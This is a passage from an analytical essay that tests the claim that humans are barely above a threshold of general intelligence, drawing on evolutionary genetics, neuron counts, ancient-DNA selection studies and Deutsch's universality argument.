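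Existing variation could support a large change, though. If 1,000 genes affect a trait equally, and the helpful variant of each has a frequency of 50 percent, then the average person has half of the possible helpful copies. Someone with all of them would be about 45 standard deviations above average. No such person has ever lived, because the combination is too unlikely, but selection can move a population towards it by making each helpful variant slightly more common. The figure of 45 is correct only if the effects of the genes simply add up, and they almost certainly stop doing so long before that extreme.

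The last two rows of the table matter most for the threshold claim. If people had 0.4 percent more children for each standard deviation of intelligence, no one living at the time would have noticed, but average intelligence would have risen by a full standard deviation over 12,000 years. That is enough to make exceptional ability many times more common. Equally weak selection against intelligence would have lowered the average by as much.

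There has been enough time since farming began for existing variants to become more or less common, so a lack of time doesn't rule out a change in human intelligence. Studies of ancient and modern DNA are needed to tell whether those variants did become more or less common. The lack of time is a much better argument against the evolution of new machinery.

### Parts that depend on each other

Yudkowsky's post describes a hypothetical gene variant B that gives individuals 5 percent more offspring, but only if they also have variant A. While only 1 percent of the population has A, B helps one carrier in a hundred, so its average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent. B is unlikely to become fixed until A is common. Once B has spread too, a modified version of A that depends on B can start to spread, and so on.

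If each step takes about a thousand generations, a mechanism built in ten steps takes 250,000 years. The steps can partly overlap, since B already has half its full advantage when half the population has A. Even so, 480 generations is less than half the time one step takes. Engineers don't have this problem, because they can design a part to work with others that don't exist yet.

Every step also has to be useful by itself. If two changes are harmful separately but helpful together, selection tends to remove each one before the other arrives. The population can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that any single change would make worse, even though a much better design may be a few changes away.

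Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe how much this matters in a standard model of evolution. The model starts with a random genome of 5 million DNA letters, and helpful mutations spread one after another. If the letters act independently, evolution changes about three quarters of them and reaches the best possible genome. If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, evolution stops after only about 17 helpful mutations (approximately ln(3*L* − 1), where *L* is the number of letters).

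The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the genome's length, so length hardly matters. Even with a genome as long as ours, which has 3 billion letters, evolution would get stuck after about 23 steps. Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows exactly where the genes that build brains fall. But the model shows that evolution can stop at a design after trying only a tiny fraction of the alternatives.

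The freely rotating wheel may be an example of a design that selection rarely reaches. By Yudkowsky's count, it has evolved only three times, and he can name two of the cases: ATP synthase, a molecule with a turning part that cells use to make their chemical fuel, and the flagellum, the spinning tail that some bacteria swim with. Both are microscopic, and it is hard to imagine the steps that would lead to an animal with wheels. A living wheel would need blood vessels and nerves, which would twist and tear as it turned, and a foot that could turn only part of the way round would probably be worse than an ordinary foot.

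Another, simpler reason animals lack wheels is that wheels work best on smooth, hard ground, which is scarce where most animals live, so the way selection searches only partly explains their absence. Some mantis shrimps roll, but they use their whole bodies. But if a better neural algorithm needed several changes that were useless separately, brains might have gone without it for hundreds of millions of years, even if it would have been useful throughout.

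### Small advantages and chance

Selection also misses improvements that are too small. The chance of 2*s* is an approximation for large populations. A comment on *seq rerun evolutions are stupid but work anyways*, a LessWrong page that reposts Yudkowsky's essay for discussion, gives a fuller formula:

chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

A mutation that doesn't affect how many offspring its carriers have can still spread to a whole population by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. Its chance of doing so is 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the population size, or 0.005 percent in a population of 10,000. A mutation that adds 0.1 percent to its carriers' offspring is about 40 times as likely to spread as a neutral one. A mutation that adds 0.001 percent is only about 1.2 times as likely, and one that subtracts 0.001 percent is about 0.8 times as likely. When effects are this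 small, a harmful mutation is about two-thirds as likely to spread as a helpful one.

The geneticist Michael Lynch calls the resulting limit the drift barrier. Selection improves a trait until the next improvement is too small to outweigh chance. In a population of size *N*, this happens at an advantage of roughly 1/(4*N*), or one extra child in 40,000 when *N* is 10,000. Bacterial populations are far larger, so selection can refine bacteria much further. Apes and humans have always had much smaller populations, so their brains may contain many small flaws that selection could never remove.

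But the barrier applies to one gene at a time, and a trait that depends on many genes can still change a great deal. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each of which had a helpful and an unhelpful variant. A helpful variant added 1 percent to fitness, too little for selection to reliably outweigh chance in so small a population. In a random genome, about 500 of the genes would have the helpful variant. Selection raised the chance that any particular gene had it only modestly, from 50 percent to about 67 percent, calculated from the information they report for each gene.

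That raises the total from 500 to about 670, an increase of roughly 11 times the standard deviation among random genomes. Selection changed the sum substantially even though it had little control over each gene. If intelligence depends on many genes whose effects mostly add up, drift may have been less of an obstacle to raising it than the barrier for single genes suggests. Drift is a more serious obstacle to a mechanism that needs one particular gene to be exactly right.

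### How much information selection can add

Several researchers have tried to find a single limit on how fast evolution can make any kind of change. They treat evolution as a process that puts information into a species. Worden measures that information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown, and selection leaves only the blue-eyed, the species has gained one bit.

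Worden first published his limit in 1995. If a pair has *n* offspring on average, the species can gain at most about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation in the long run. With four offspring per pair, two must die or remain childless for the population to stay the same size. Removing half of the candidates provides as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the limit is one bit. This limit applies to all the species' traits combined, including its immune system, limbs and brain.

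Real evolution should usually be slower. Worden imagines a new trait that takes 40 bits to specify and gives its owners 20 percent more offspring, such as an organ that lets a fish detect electric fields. The chance of getting all 40 bits right by luck is about one in a trillion, so the trait has to evolve in stages. He assumes ten stages of 4 bits, each adding 2 percent more offspring. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right combination by chance, and these individuals need about 130 generations to become half the population. All ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which is more than 30,000 years at human generation lengths, not counting any time spent waiting for mutations.

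In 1999 the physicist David MacKay derived a much faster rate. In his model, the population doubles each generation and then loses its less fit half, and fitness is the number of good bits in a genome of *G* bits. Sexual reproduction mixes the genomes, which keeps the standard deviation of fitness at around √*G*. Removing the less fit half therefore raises average fitness by a similar amount every generation. Worden takes the human genome to have about 100 million such bits, which would allow gains of up to 10,000 bits per generation in MacKay's model, ten thousand times Worden's own limit.

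Worden calls MacKay's assumption about fitness absurd. Whether a protein works depends on how it folds, and no one can predict that by counting good DNA letters. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if a single enzyme is missing, however good the others are. He thinks multiplying the contributions of different parts is more realistic, so that one zero makes the whole product zero.

This objection is strong for organs and enzymes but weaker for a trait like height, where thousands of small effects roughly add up. Worden's example also depends on its ten stages happening one after another. If they were independent improvements, sexual reproduction would let them spread at the same time and combine them in the same individuals. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether brains improve through many small effects that add up, as height does, or through a sequence of stages, as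 a new sense organ does.

Hledík and his co-authors have since proved a more general limit, for populations with or without sexual reproduction. It can be *N* times higher than the early limits, where *N* is the population size, if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection is inefficient because much of its effect is to make a variant spread faster, and only the final outcome counts as information. They measure the amount of selection by how unequal individuals are in fitness. In the extreme case, where only carriers of a new variant reproduce and it takes over in one generation, selection yields one bit per unit, while very weak selection can yield up to *N* bits per unit.

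In their human example, a breeding population of 10,000 with modest differences in fitness, the limit would allow 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. They think it unlikely that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and some would have reversed earlier gains. But their result removes the basis for treating one bit per generation as a firm law.

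Worden applies his limit to the brain. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, or about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, the total would be at most 10 million bits. The human brain has grown rapidly for only about the last 2 million years. Worden counts this as 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long. With 25-year generations, the period covers 80,000 generations and allows 8,000 bits, less than a thousandth of the total. The gain since farming began would be 48 bits, roughly one new trait of the kind he imagines for the fish. He concludes that human brains mostly have more of the circuits that other primates have.

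Worden also uses the limit to reject a theory from Noam Chomsky and several co-authors that human language depends on a mental operation called "merge," which appeared in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. If merge takes 24 bits to specify, Worden calculates, the chance that it would appear by luck in a population of about 8,000 is roughly 1 in 2,000. But this is the chance for one generation. Over the 8,000 generations in the last 200,000 years, we would expect about four people to have been born with merge if each birth were an independent chance to get it. The calculation makes it very unlikely that a complicated mechanism appeared all at once, but it doesn't rule out a simple one.

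An instruction to keep producing brain cells for longer during development might take only a few bits to encode, and it could double the size of a brain. Worden's limit, if right, restricts how much new design a brain can gain in a given time, but a small amount of new design could still have made humans much more intelligent.

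## What has changed in human brains and genes

Biologists can test the stagnation claim by comparing humans with other living animals to see how much of the human brain was inherited from earlier primates. They can also use ancient DNA and old skulls to check whether people have changed since farming began.

### A large primate brain

Textbooks long gave the number of neurons in a human brain as 100 billion, but there was no good way to count them until the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed one in 2005. They ground preserved brain tissue in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Then they stained the neurons' nuclei and counted them in samples of the resulting liquid. In 2009, their group used the method on the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons.

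Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) compares this count with those of other species. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times heavier, because its neurons are also bigger, while the same increase makes a primate brain only about 11 times heavier. A rodent would therefore need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have as many neurons as a person. By the primate rule, a brain as heavy as ours should have about 93 billion neurons, which is close to the actual human count.

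| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 14 million |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee (estimates) | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Neuron counts help explain why elephants are not superintelligent, a puzzle raised by Bengio. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but about 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of the brain's planning and reasoning, has only a third as many neurons as ours.

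Whales are harder to explain. Using a different counting method, Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex (most of the cerebral cortex), roughly twice as many as humans. If the estimate is right, having many cortical neurons is not enough to produce technology, though whales may also lack technology because they have no hands.

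Researchers disagree about whether the human brain has unusual proportions. Gabi and colleagues reported in 2016 that the prefrontal cortex, which Yudkowsky mentions as a part that grew, has about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Donahue and colleagues found in 2018 that its share of the cortex's grey matter is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Even a 1.2-fold difference is modest compared with the overall increase in neurons.

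Neuron counts are evidence only about size. A brain could have the number of neurons that the primate rule predicts and still learn in a new way.

### The same circuits in other mammals

The cortex has the same basic plan in nearly all mammals, with up to six layers and similar kinds of cells connected in similar ways. In 2023, Jorstad and colleagues compared gene activity in more than half a million cell nuclei from one region of the cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey. Nearly all the cell types were common to all five species. Human cells differed from those of the other species in the activity of several hundred genes, many of which are involved in connections between neurons.

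Experiments on ferrets suggest that one learning method can serve many purposes. In work reported in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The ferrets could also use this cortex to see, though less sharply than with normal visual cortex.

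Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, used evidence of this kind to build a general theory in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He argues that genes specify a fairly simple learning system, and that nearly everything else comes from its size and experience. A mouse's brain already has all the main components of a human brain, and he thinks humans added nothing important to the design of earlier primates except scale. Humans are a recent species and breed slowly, so he argues that most of the evolution of the brain's circuits must have happened many millions of years ago, in ancestors that bred faster. Worden reached a similar conclusion from his limit on how much information selection can add.

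Cannell also points out that large brains with similar abilities evolved separately in primates, whales, elephants and some birds. If workable designs evolved several times, a good learning system is probably not a rare accident. This is stronger evidence that such designs are easy to reach than that they are optimal.

Critics of Cannell on LessWrong reply that what matters is what a brain can learn to do. A child who understands addition can add numbers of any length without memorising every possible sum. A larger brain may have room for methods that a smaller one can never learn, so people could think in ways chimpanzees can't even if both species inherited the same neural algorithm. This is compatible with the stagnation claim, because the algorithm does not include what a brain has learned. But it means an old algorithm is no reason to expect human thought to be merely faster or more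 detailed than a chimpanzee's.

### Genes that make more neurons

Geneticists have found several changes unique to the human line, and the best understood ones affect the number of neurons. *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* (Florio and colleagues, 2015) describes a gene that arose about 5 million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older one. When Florio's team switched it on in the brains of mouse embryos, the embryos produced more of the cells that make neurons. In some of them the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice, began to fold. In 2020, Heide and colleagues gave the gene to marmosets, small monkeys with nearly smooth brains. The fetuses developed a larger cortex with folds, and the researchers ended the experiment before birth for ethical reasons.

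Another group of genes, NOTCH2NL, became active in human ancestors 3 to 4 million years ago. In 2018, a team deleted these genes from human stem cells and grew the cells into organoids, small clumps of brain tissue. Without the genes, the cells turned into neurons too early, and the organoids stayed smaller. People who are missing a stretch of DNA in this part of the genome often have unusually small heads, while people with an extra copy often have large ones.

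Some changes affect when genes are active. Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other animals for tens of millions of years and then changed quickly in the human line. Geneticists have found about 3,000 of them, and most seem to work as switches for nearby genes. In 2015, Boyd and colleagues gave some mouse embryos the human version of one such switch, HARE5, and others the chimpanzee version. The cortex grew about 12 percent larger in the embryos with the human version.

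All of these experiments bear on size, and Worden's limit leaves room for simple changes of this kind.

One disputed result concerns the gene TKTL1, whose protein differs by a single amino acid between nearly all living people and Neanderthals. Pinson and colleagues reported in 2022, in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals*, that the modern version increased the number of neuron-producing cells in mouse and ferret embryos, and that human organoids with the Neanderthal version had fewer of these cells. In a 2023 comment, Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri objected that some people alive today carry the older version, with no sign that it harms them. The experiments may still have measured a real effect on developing tissue, but this one change is unlikely to have given modern humans abilities that Neanderthals lacked. Even if it did,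 TKTL1 would be another gene that acts by increasing the number of neurons.

### Genes that change connections and learning

A few human changes come closer to altering the neural algorithm. The gene SRGAP2C, which arose by duplication more than 2 million years ago, makes connections between neurons develop more slowly and in greater numbers. In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function* (2021), Schmidt and colleagues gave the gene to mice. Neurons in the upper layers of the cortex received more connections from other cortical areas, and the mice were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

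Damage to the gene FOXP2 affects speech, and the protein it encodes differs by two amino acids between humans and chimpanzees. Schreiweis and colleagues (2014) found that mice with a humanised version of the gene switched sooner from finding their way through a maze step by step to following the route out of habit. Han and colleagues (2013) injected newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia, the cells that support neurons. The human cells spread through much of the forebrain. When the mice were adults, the connections between their neurons strengthened more readily, and they learned several tasks faster than mice that had received glia from other mice.

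These results show that human evolution changed more than the number of neurons. But in each case an ordinary mouse brain could use the human part, which suggests that humans and mice have compatible systems with different settings. The difference may be like raising a program's learning rate or adding connections to its network without rewriting the program. Human glia may use more energy than mouse glia, which could explain why mice didn't evolve them.

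Human brains also develop slowly. Liu and colleagues (2012) found that the activity of genes involved in building connections between neurons peaks within the first year in the prefrontal cortex of chimpanzees and macaques, but at around age five in humans. A longer period of rapid change gives children more time to learn from other people while their brains are still forming. Lengthening this period may require only a change in when existing genes are active.

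The connections between distant regions changed as well. In 2008, Rilling and colleagues used brain scans to trace the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking areas that humans use for language. The bundle extends much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees and macaques. Of the known differences, this is the most plausible candidate for a new arrangement of circuits. But it could also be an old pathway that grew along with the regions it connects, and a scan of its route is not enough to tell which.

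The evidence fits a moderate version of the primate-brain claim. The human brain is a greatly enlarged primate brain, but its development, wiring and settings also changed. Nobody has found a new learning rule, but the usual methods would probably miss one that depended on small changes to hundreds of genes.

The genes ARHGAP11B, NOTCH2NL and SRGAP2C are all more than 2 million years old, and Neanderthals had them too. So none of them could be the late improvement in learning that would put *Homo sapiens* well above the threshold.

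### The missing sweep

If a single gene variant had made people modern, it would have carried the DNA around it to everyone as it spread. All living people would then have inherited that stretch of the genome from one fairly recent ancestor. Mallick and colleagues looked for such stretches in 2016. They found none where nearly everyone's shared ancestor lived more recently than 400,000 to 500,000 years ago, according to the Harvard geneticist David Reich, who took part in the work and described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* (2026).

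This counts against Klein's theory that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago produced modern behaviour. But many variants may each have become slightly more common, since selection can raise a trait that way without leaving such a mark. To detect that kind of change, geneticists need DNA from many people who lived at different times.

### Selection since the last Ice Age

Reich's laboratory now has that DNA for Europe and the Near East. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied 15,836 people who lived there over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. Their project produced new data for 10,016 of the ancient individuals.

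Migration makes selection hard to detect. When herders from the steppe moved into Europe about 4,500 years ago, almost every gene variant there became more or less common, whether it was useful or not. The team therefore tested whether knowing when someone lived helped predict which variants they carried, after accounting for their genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample. Reich compares the data to an archipelago of small populations, each isolated for a few centuries. If the same variant slowly becomes more common on most of the islands, selection is the likely cause.

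Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where they estimate the probability of selection is above 99 percent. Earlier studies of ancient DNA had found at most 21. Outside the immune region, where signals are strongest, the typical variant at these places had an advantage or disadvantage of about 0.9 percent per generation. Using a looser standard, they estimate that selection acted on at least 3,800 places. Yet selection in a consistent direction accounts for only about 2 percent of all changes in variant frequencies.

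The strongest signals of selection are mostly in immunity genes. Selection on those genes and on metabolism became stronger in the Bronze Age, when people lived in denser settlements and closer to their animals. Variants that affect the brain are not especially common among the strong signals. That could mean selection did not act on the brain, or that it acted on so many genes at once that few of them changed much.

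To distinguish these, the team used polygenic scores. Geneticists compare the DNA of many living people to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait. A person's score is the sum of the estimates for all the variants they carry. One unit below is a standard deviation of the score among people today.

| Trait that the score predicts today | Change over 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 |
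| Scores on intelligence tests | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |
| Brain volume | no detectable change |

The rise in the score for intelligence tests has a standard error of 0.12, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the method is sound. Nearly all of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. Reich places the fastest rise between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, when the score was increasing by about two standard deviations per 10,000 years.

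If ability rose along with the score, then human brains improved after farming began, and the strictest version of step 4 is false. How much this matters for the threshold claim depends on whether the signal is real and what the score measures.

### Doubts about the signal

Geneticists have made this kind of mistake before. For about a decade they believed that selection had made northern Europeans taller, but in 2019 they found that population stratification explained most or all of the evidence. Stratification means that groups differ in both their genes and their circumstances, so a variant that is common in a tall group looks as if it increases height even when it has no effect. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, an essay by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, describes how the error also encouraged speculation about recent selection on head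 size.

Akbari and colleagues took precautions against this. Height showed an enormous signal that disappeared when they corrected for population structure. They also repeated the test for schooling with genetic associations from East Asia, whose population structure is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and found the same trend. A test based on comparisons within families, which stratification cannot affect, gave weaker support. All three of its measures pointed upwards, but such results would arise by chance 2 to 3 percent of the time, and they had tested many traits.

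The New York Times (2026) reported doubts from other geneticists on the day of publication. Gusev questioned the statistical methods and said the findings "still require a leap of faith." Graham Coop of the University of California, Davis, thinks many of the thousands of weaker signals may have causes other than selection. Iain Mathieson, who led the first such survey in Reich's laboratory in 2015, finds the results for traits like schooling less convincing than those for the 479 individual variants. The East Asian comparison is the best answer to these doubts, because it is hard to see how stratification could produce the same pattern at both ends of a continent. However, the comparison covers schooling, not intelligence tests.

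### What the score measures

Schooling and intelligence tests did not exist 8,000 years ago, so selection must have acted on something else, but it is hard to tell what. Akbari and colleagues split the genetic associations with schooling into a part that also predicts cognitive test results and a part that does not. Both parts showed selection, neither clearly more than the other. The variants that raise the schooling and intelligence scores also tend to lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection for a healthier metabolism could have raised both scores.

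The timing of parenthood is another candidate. Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that the score for schooling had fallen in Iceland over the previous century. Reich notes that the score also predicts how late women have their first child, and that its link with schooling disappears once researchers allow for age at first birth. He suggests that the score may partly reflect a tendency to delay rewards, or to have fewer children and invest more in each. Either tendency could be an advantage in some periods and not in others.

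A genetic variant can also affect schooling without affecting the student's brain. The sociologist Christopher Jencks pointed out that if a country kept red-haired children out of school, genes for red hair would look like genes for ignorance. *A reply to Harden* (Coop and Przeworski, 2022) criticises a book by the psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden for attributing all of the genetic signals for schooling to the student's own brain. Some of those signals reflect the parents' genes, which influence the home in which a child grows up.

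This objection is weaker for test scores. Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* reprints the abstract of a study that compared siblings, who grow up in the same home. The study's polygenic score predicted differences between siblings about 88 percent as well as it predicted differences between unrelated people. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with general ability about 0.45 standard deviations higher.

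The same study illustrates why scores transfer poorly. The variants in a score often have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited along with variants that do, and which variants are inherited together differs between populations and changes over time. Among African Americans, the score's effect was only 66 percent as large. Prehistoric foragers are much further from modern Britons in both time and way of life. Reich says that Europe's hunter-gatherers had genetic scores for intelligence tests three standard deviations below today's average, while the farmers who migrated into the region had scores level with it. That jump came from migration and does not reliably measure how the two groups' abilities differed.

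If the score that Akbari's team used predicts ability as well as the one in the sibling study, and did so equally well in the past, a rise of 0.74 in the score would correspond to about 0.33 standard deviations of ability, or 5 IQ points. The true rise could be larger, because the score misses many variants that selection would also have made more common. It could also be zero, if selection was for metabolism or late parenthood instead. A rise of 5 points in 400 generations would need only weak selection. If half the variation in ability is heritable, it would take about 0.2 percent more children per standard deviation of ability.

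A change of a few IQ points would put humans only slightly further above the threshold, so the threshold claim could still be true. The change is smaller than the typical difference between two siblings, and tiny compared with the difference between humans and chimpanzees. It also can't explain the start of farming, since most of it came thousands of years later and the data cover only one region.

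### The hundredfold acceleration

The hundredfold acceleration that Yudkowsky mentions comes from *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007). Hawks and colleagues searched the DNA of living people for variants surrounded by long stretches of identical DNA. Such stretches break up over the generations, so a common variant that still has one probably spread quickly. The team based its estimate on the large number of such variants it found, and attributed the acceleration to population growth, because more births produce more helpful mutations.

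Later research was hard to reconcile with this. If new mutations had been spreading at that rate for long, there should be many variants that everyone in one part of the world has and nobody elsewhere has. Europeans and East Asians separated 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, but geneticists have found almost no such differences between them.

Akbari's results partly support Hawks. Selection has been widespread in the last 10,000 years, and probably stronger than before. But Akbari and colleagues find that at most a third of the variants fit the pattern of a new mutation spreading steadily since it arose. Most of the others were already old when selection began to favour them, so a greater supply of mutations can't be the main cause. Reich adds that selection can act on a 1 percent advantage in a population of a thousand. He thinks the change in how people lived matters more than population growth.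 The figure of one hundred remains unconfirmed, because the ancient DNA does not go back far enough to measure the earlier rate.

### Have brains shrunk?

Some anthropologists think the human brain has shrunk. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost a thousand skulls, from early apes to modern people, to find when the trend in brain size changed. It found that growth sped up about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. The paper compares people to ants, whose colonies can divide the work of gathering information. As societies became more complex and people began to write things down, each person may not have needed as large a brain.

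Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the same data in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* and found no shrinkage. More than half the skulls came from the last hundred years, and only 23 came from the period around the supposed change. Those 23 were from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. Villmoare and Grabowski concluded that brain size has been stable for at least 30,000 years, and probably since *Homo sapiens* appeared. DeSilva's group replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk and that the open questions are when and why.

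The criticism of the date is convincing, since 23 skulls from around the world can't date a turning point to within a few centuries. A slower decline since the Ice Age is still possible, though people's bodies also became smaller in many places, which would account for part of it. The ancient DNA does little to support the comparison with ants. Akbari and colleagues found no selection on variants for brain volume, and the genetic score for intelligence test performance was rising fastest at about the time when people supposedly had less need for large brains.

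Even if brains did shrink somewhat, it isn't clear that people became less able. Brain size correlates only weakly with intelligence among living people, and selection could have made brains more compact to save energy. The skull evidence therefore does little to support or undermine the threshold claim.

### Why a trait might stay the same

If human intelligence has changed little since some hominids first became capable of civilization, there are several possible reasons, and they have different implications.

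Selection may not have had enough time, as the timing argument assumes. Only this explanation directly supports the threshold claim, because it implies that humans crossed the threshold recently. It explains the absence of new circuits well, since they take hundreds of thousands of years to evolve, but it doesn't explain the mix of existing variants well, because Akbari's results suggest that a few thousand years can noticeably shift a complex trait.

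The drawbacks of greater intelligence may also have outweighed its benefits. Patel asked Reich whether evolution had left room for higher intelligence, since disease seems to have mattered more in recent selection. Reich thought it had, as it had for height, but expected that a large increase would require sacrificing something else. If the benefits and drawbacks had balanced 300,000 years ago, people could have stayed at the same level of intelligence ever since, waiting for a stable climate. That level could have been just above the threshold of general intelligence or far above it. Machines might still go well beyond it, because they don't have to fit through a birth canal or live on foraged food.

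Or selection may have had no improvement within reach. This can't be true of small improvements, since living people differ genetically in ability and selection could have favoured the variants that help. It could be true of neural algorithms, if a better one required several changes that were useless on their own. Brains could have stopped improving at a mediocre design that engineers can surpass or at the best possible one, so here too the stopping point need not be near the threshold.

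The longer a feature has stayed the same, the less plausible it is that evolution lacked the time to change it. The layered cortex is well over 100 million years old, so selection had ample opportunity to replace it. This suggests that the alternatives had too many disadvantages or that evolution could not reach them.

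## What the threshold could be

Humans and chimpanzees have brains with the same basic plan, but only humans have built cities. Laland and Seed (2021) write in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that what makes human thought unique "remains poorly understood". The explanation affects how far machines could surpass humans. If an all-or-nothing ability made civilization possible, a machine could have it too, but that ability wouldn't put the machine ahead of humans as it put humans ahead of apes. If humans simply had more of something that apes also have, machines could have even more of it.

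### Universality

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind could understand. He compares this with other systems that abruptly gained unlimited reach. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits whose values depend on their position can write any number. An alphabet can also spell new words, which a script with one sign per word has no way to write. Deutsch thinks the minds of human ancestors made a similar jump.

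If Deutsch is right, no machine could have a kind of understanding that people can't have. He argues that anyone who expects such a machine must think part of the world is inexplicable, which he likens to believing in the supernatural. That doesn't follow, because the tides have an explanation that no dog can grasp. Deutsch would answer that people explain things and dogs don't. But this assumes that a mind able to explain some things can explain everything, which is the point in dispute.

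Deutsch also explains the long delay before farming in an unusual way. He proposes that creativity first spread because it helped children learn their group's customs, which they have to do by guessing what adults mean. Early societies then suppressed most new ideas, so people could have been universal explainers for hundreds of thousands of years without building much. In that case, even a long delay would not have pushed their capacity to understand past the threshold, because there would be nothing further to gain.

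Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) includes a similar idea, a fictional "General Intelligence Theorem" which holds that a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky points out that this is why Egan's future has no superintelligences, although human-level minds run on fast computers. He thinks the theorem was inspired by Turing-completeness, a computer's ability to run any program that other computers can. Very simple systems have it, including the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few rules. Such a system could apparently simulate anything that obeys the laws of physics, including brains. A person with a pencil and enough paper could do the same, so it seems that no mind could do anything a person can't.

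Yudkowsky replies that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. He imagines that one of them is immortal, never gets bored, and uses an endless paper tape to simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't, because nothing in their own brain represents the subject in a usable way. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse could run the same simulation. Turing-completeness therefore can't be what separates humans from other animals.

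The simulation would also be very slow. A person writing one step per second would need about 3 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought, if each second of brain activity takes 10¹⁴ steps, or roughly one for each connection between neurons.

Deutsch could accept all this, because his claim is about the ability to create explanations, and following rules on paper doesn't require that ability. He could also say that people who failed at linear algebra lacked interest, time or a good teacher. Yudkowsky thinks some people probably could never understand it, but he offers no evidence beyond their failures.

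### Understanding with a pencil

One test is whether people can overcome the limits of their memory. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) gives a grammatical sentence that people struggle to follow: "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed." With a pencil, a reader can work out that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed. The reader then understands the sentence, unlike the person simulating von Neumann. So notes on paper can sometimes extend understanding, which favours Deutsch's view.

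They help less when the material is very long. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, but they needed a computer to check well over a thousand cases. A mathematician can understand their strategy and check any single case, but nobody has the whole proof in mind at once. Someone who read one step per second for 16 hours a day would get through about 1.7 billion steps in 80 years. A proof with a trillion steps would take about 600 such lifetimes.

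A civilization could divide up the reading or let software check the proof. People would then know that the result was true without any of them knowing why. Similarly, in the board game Go, the only reason people can give for a move may be that a program rates it best, because the full reason is a comparison of far too many continuations for a person to follow. Whether people could "in principle" understand such things depends partly on what counts as understanding. In practice, a machine that understood in a minute what would take 600 lifetimes to read would be far beyond any person. Even if universality is true, it limits machines much less than it first seems to.

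### Generality in degrees

Yudkowsky thinks a real threshold of generality, if there is one, lies above humans. He describes a mind that could quickly develop suitable ways to represent almost any solvable problem, for instance by rewriting its own source code. People can't redesign their brains like this, although they can learn new ideas. He prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, which leaves room for a mind with even more general intelligence than ours.

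*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion website to the book he wrote with Nate Soares, takes the same position. People have outflown falcons and dived deeper than sperm whales in vehicles of their own design, but they can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs. Their ability to learn is therefore broad but not universal.

The page compares two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the way to the shops and to her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town and could help plan another town. More general minds may rely more on reusable knowledge like Beth's. According to the page, no mature formal theory of generality exists. Without one, nobody can calculate how far humans are from the most general mind possible.

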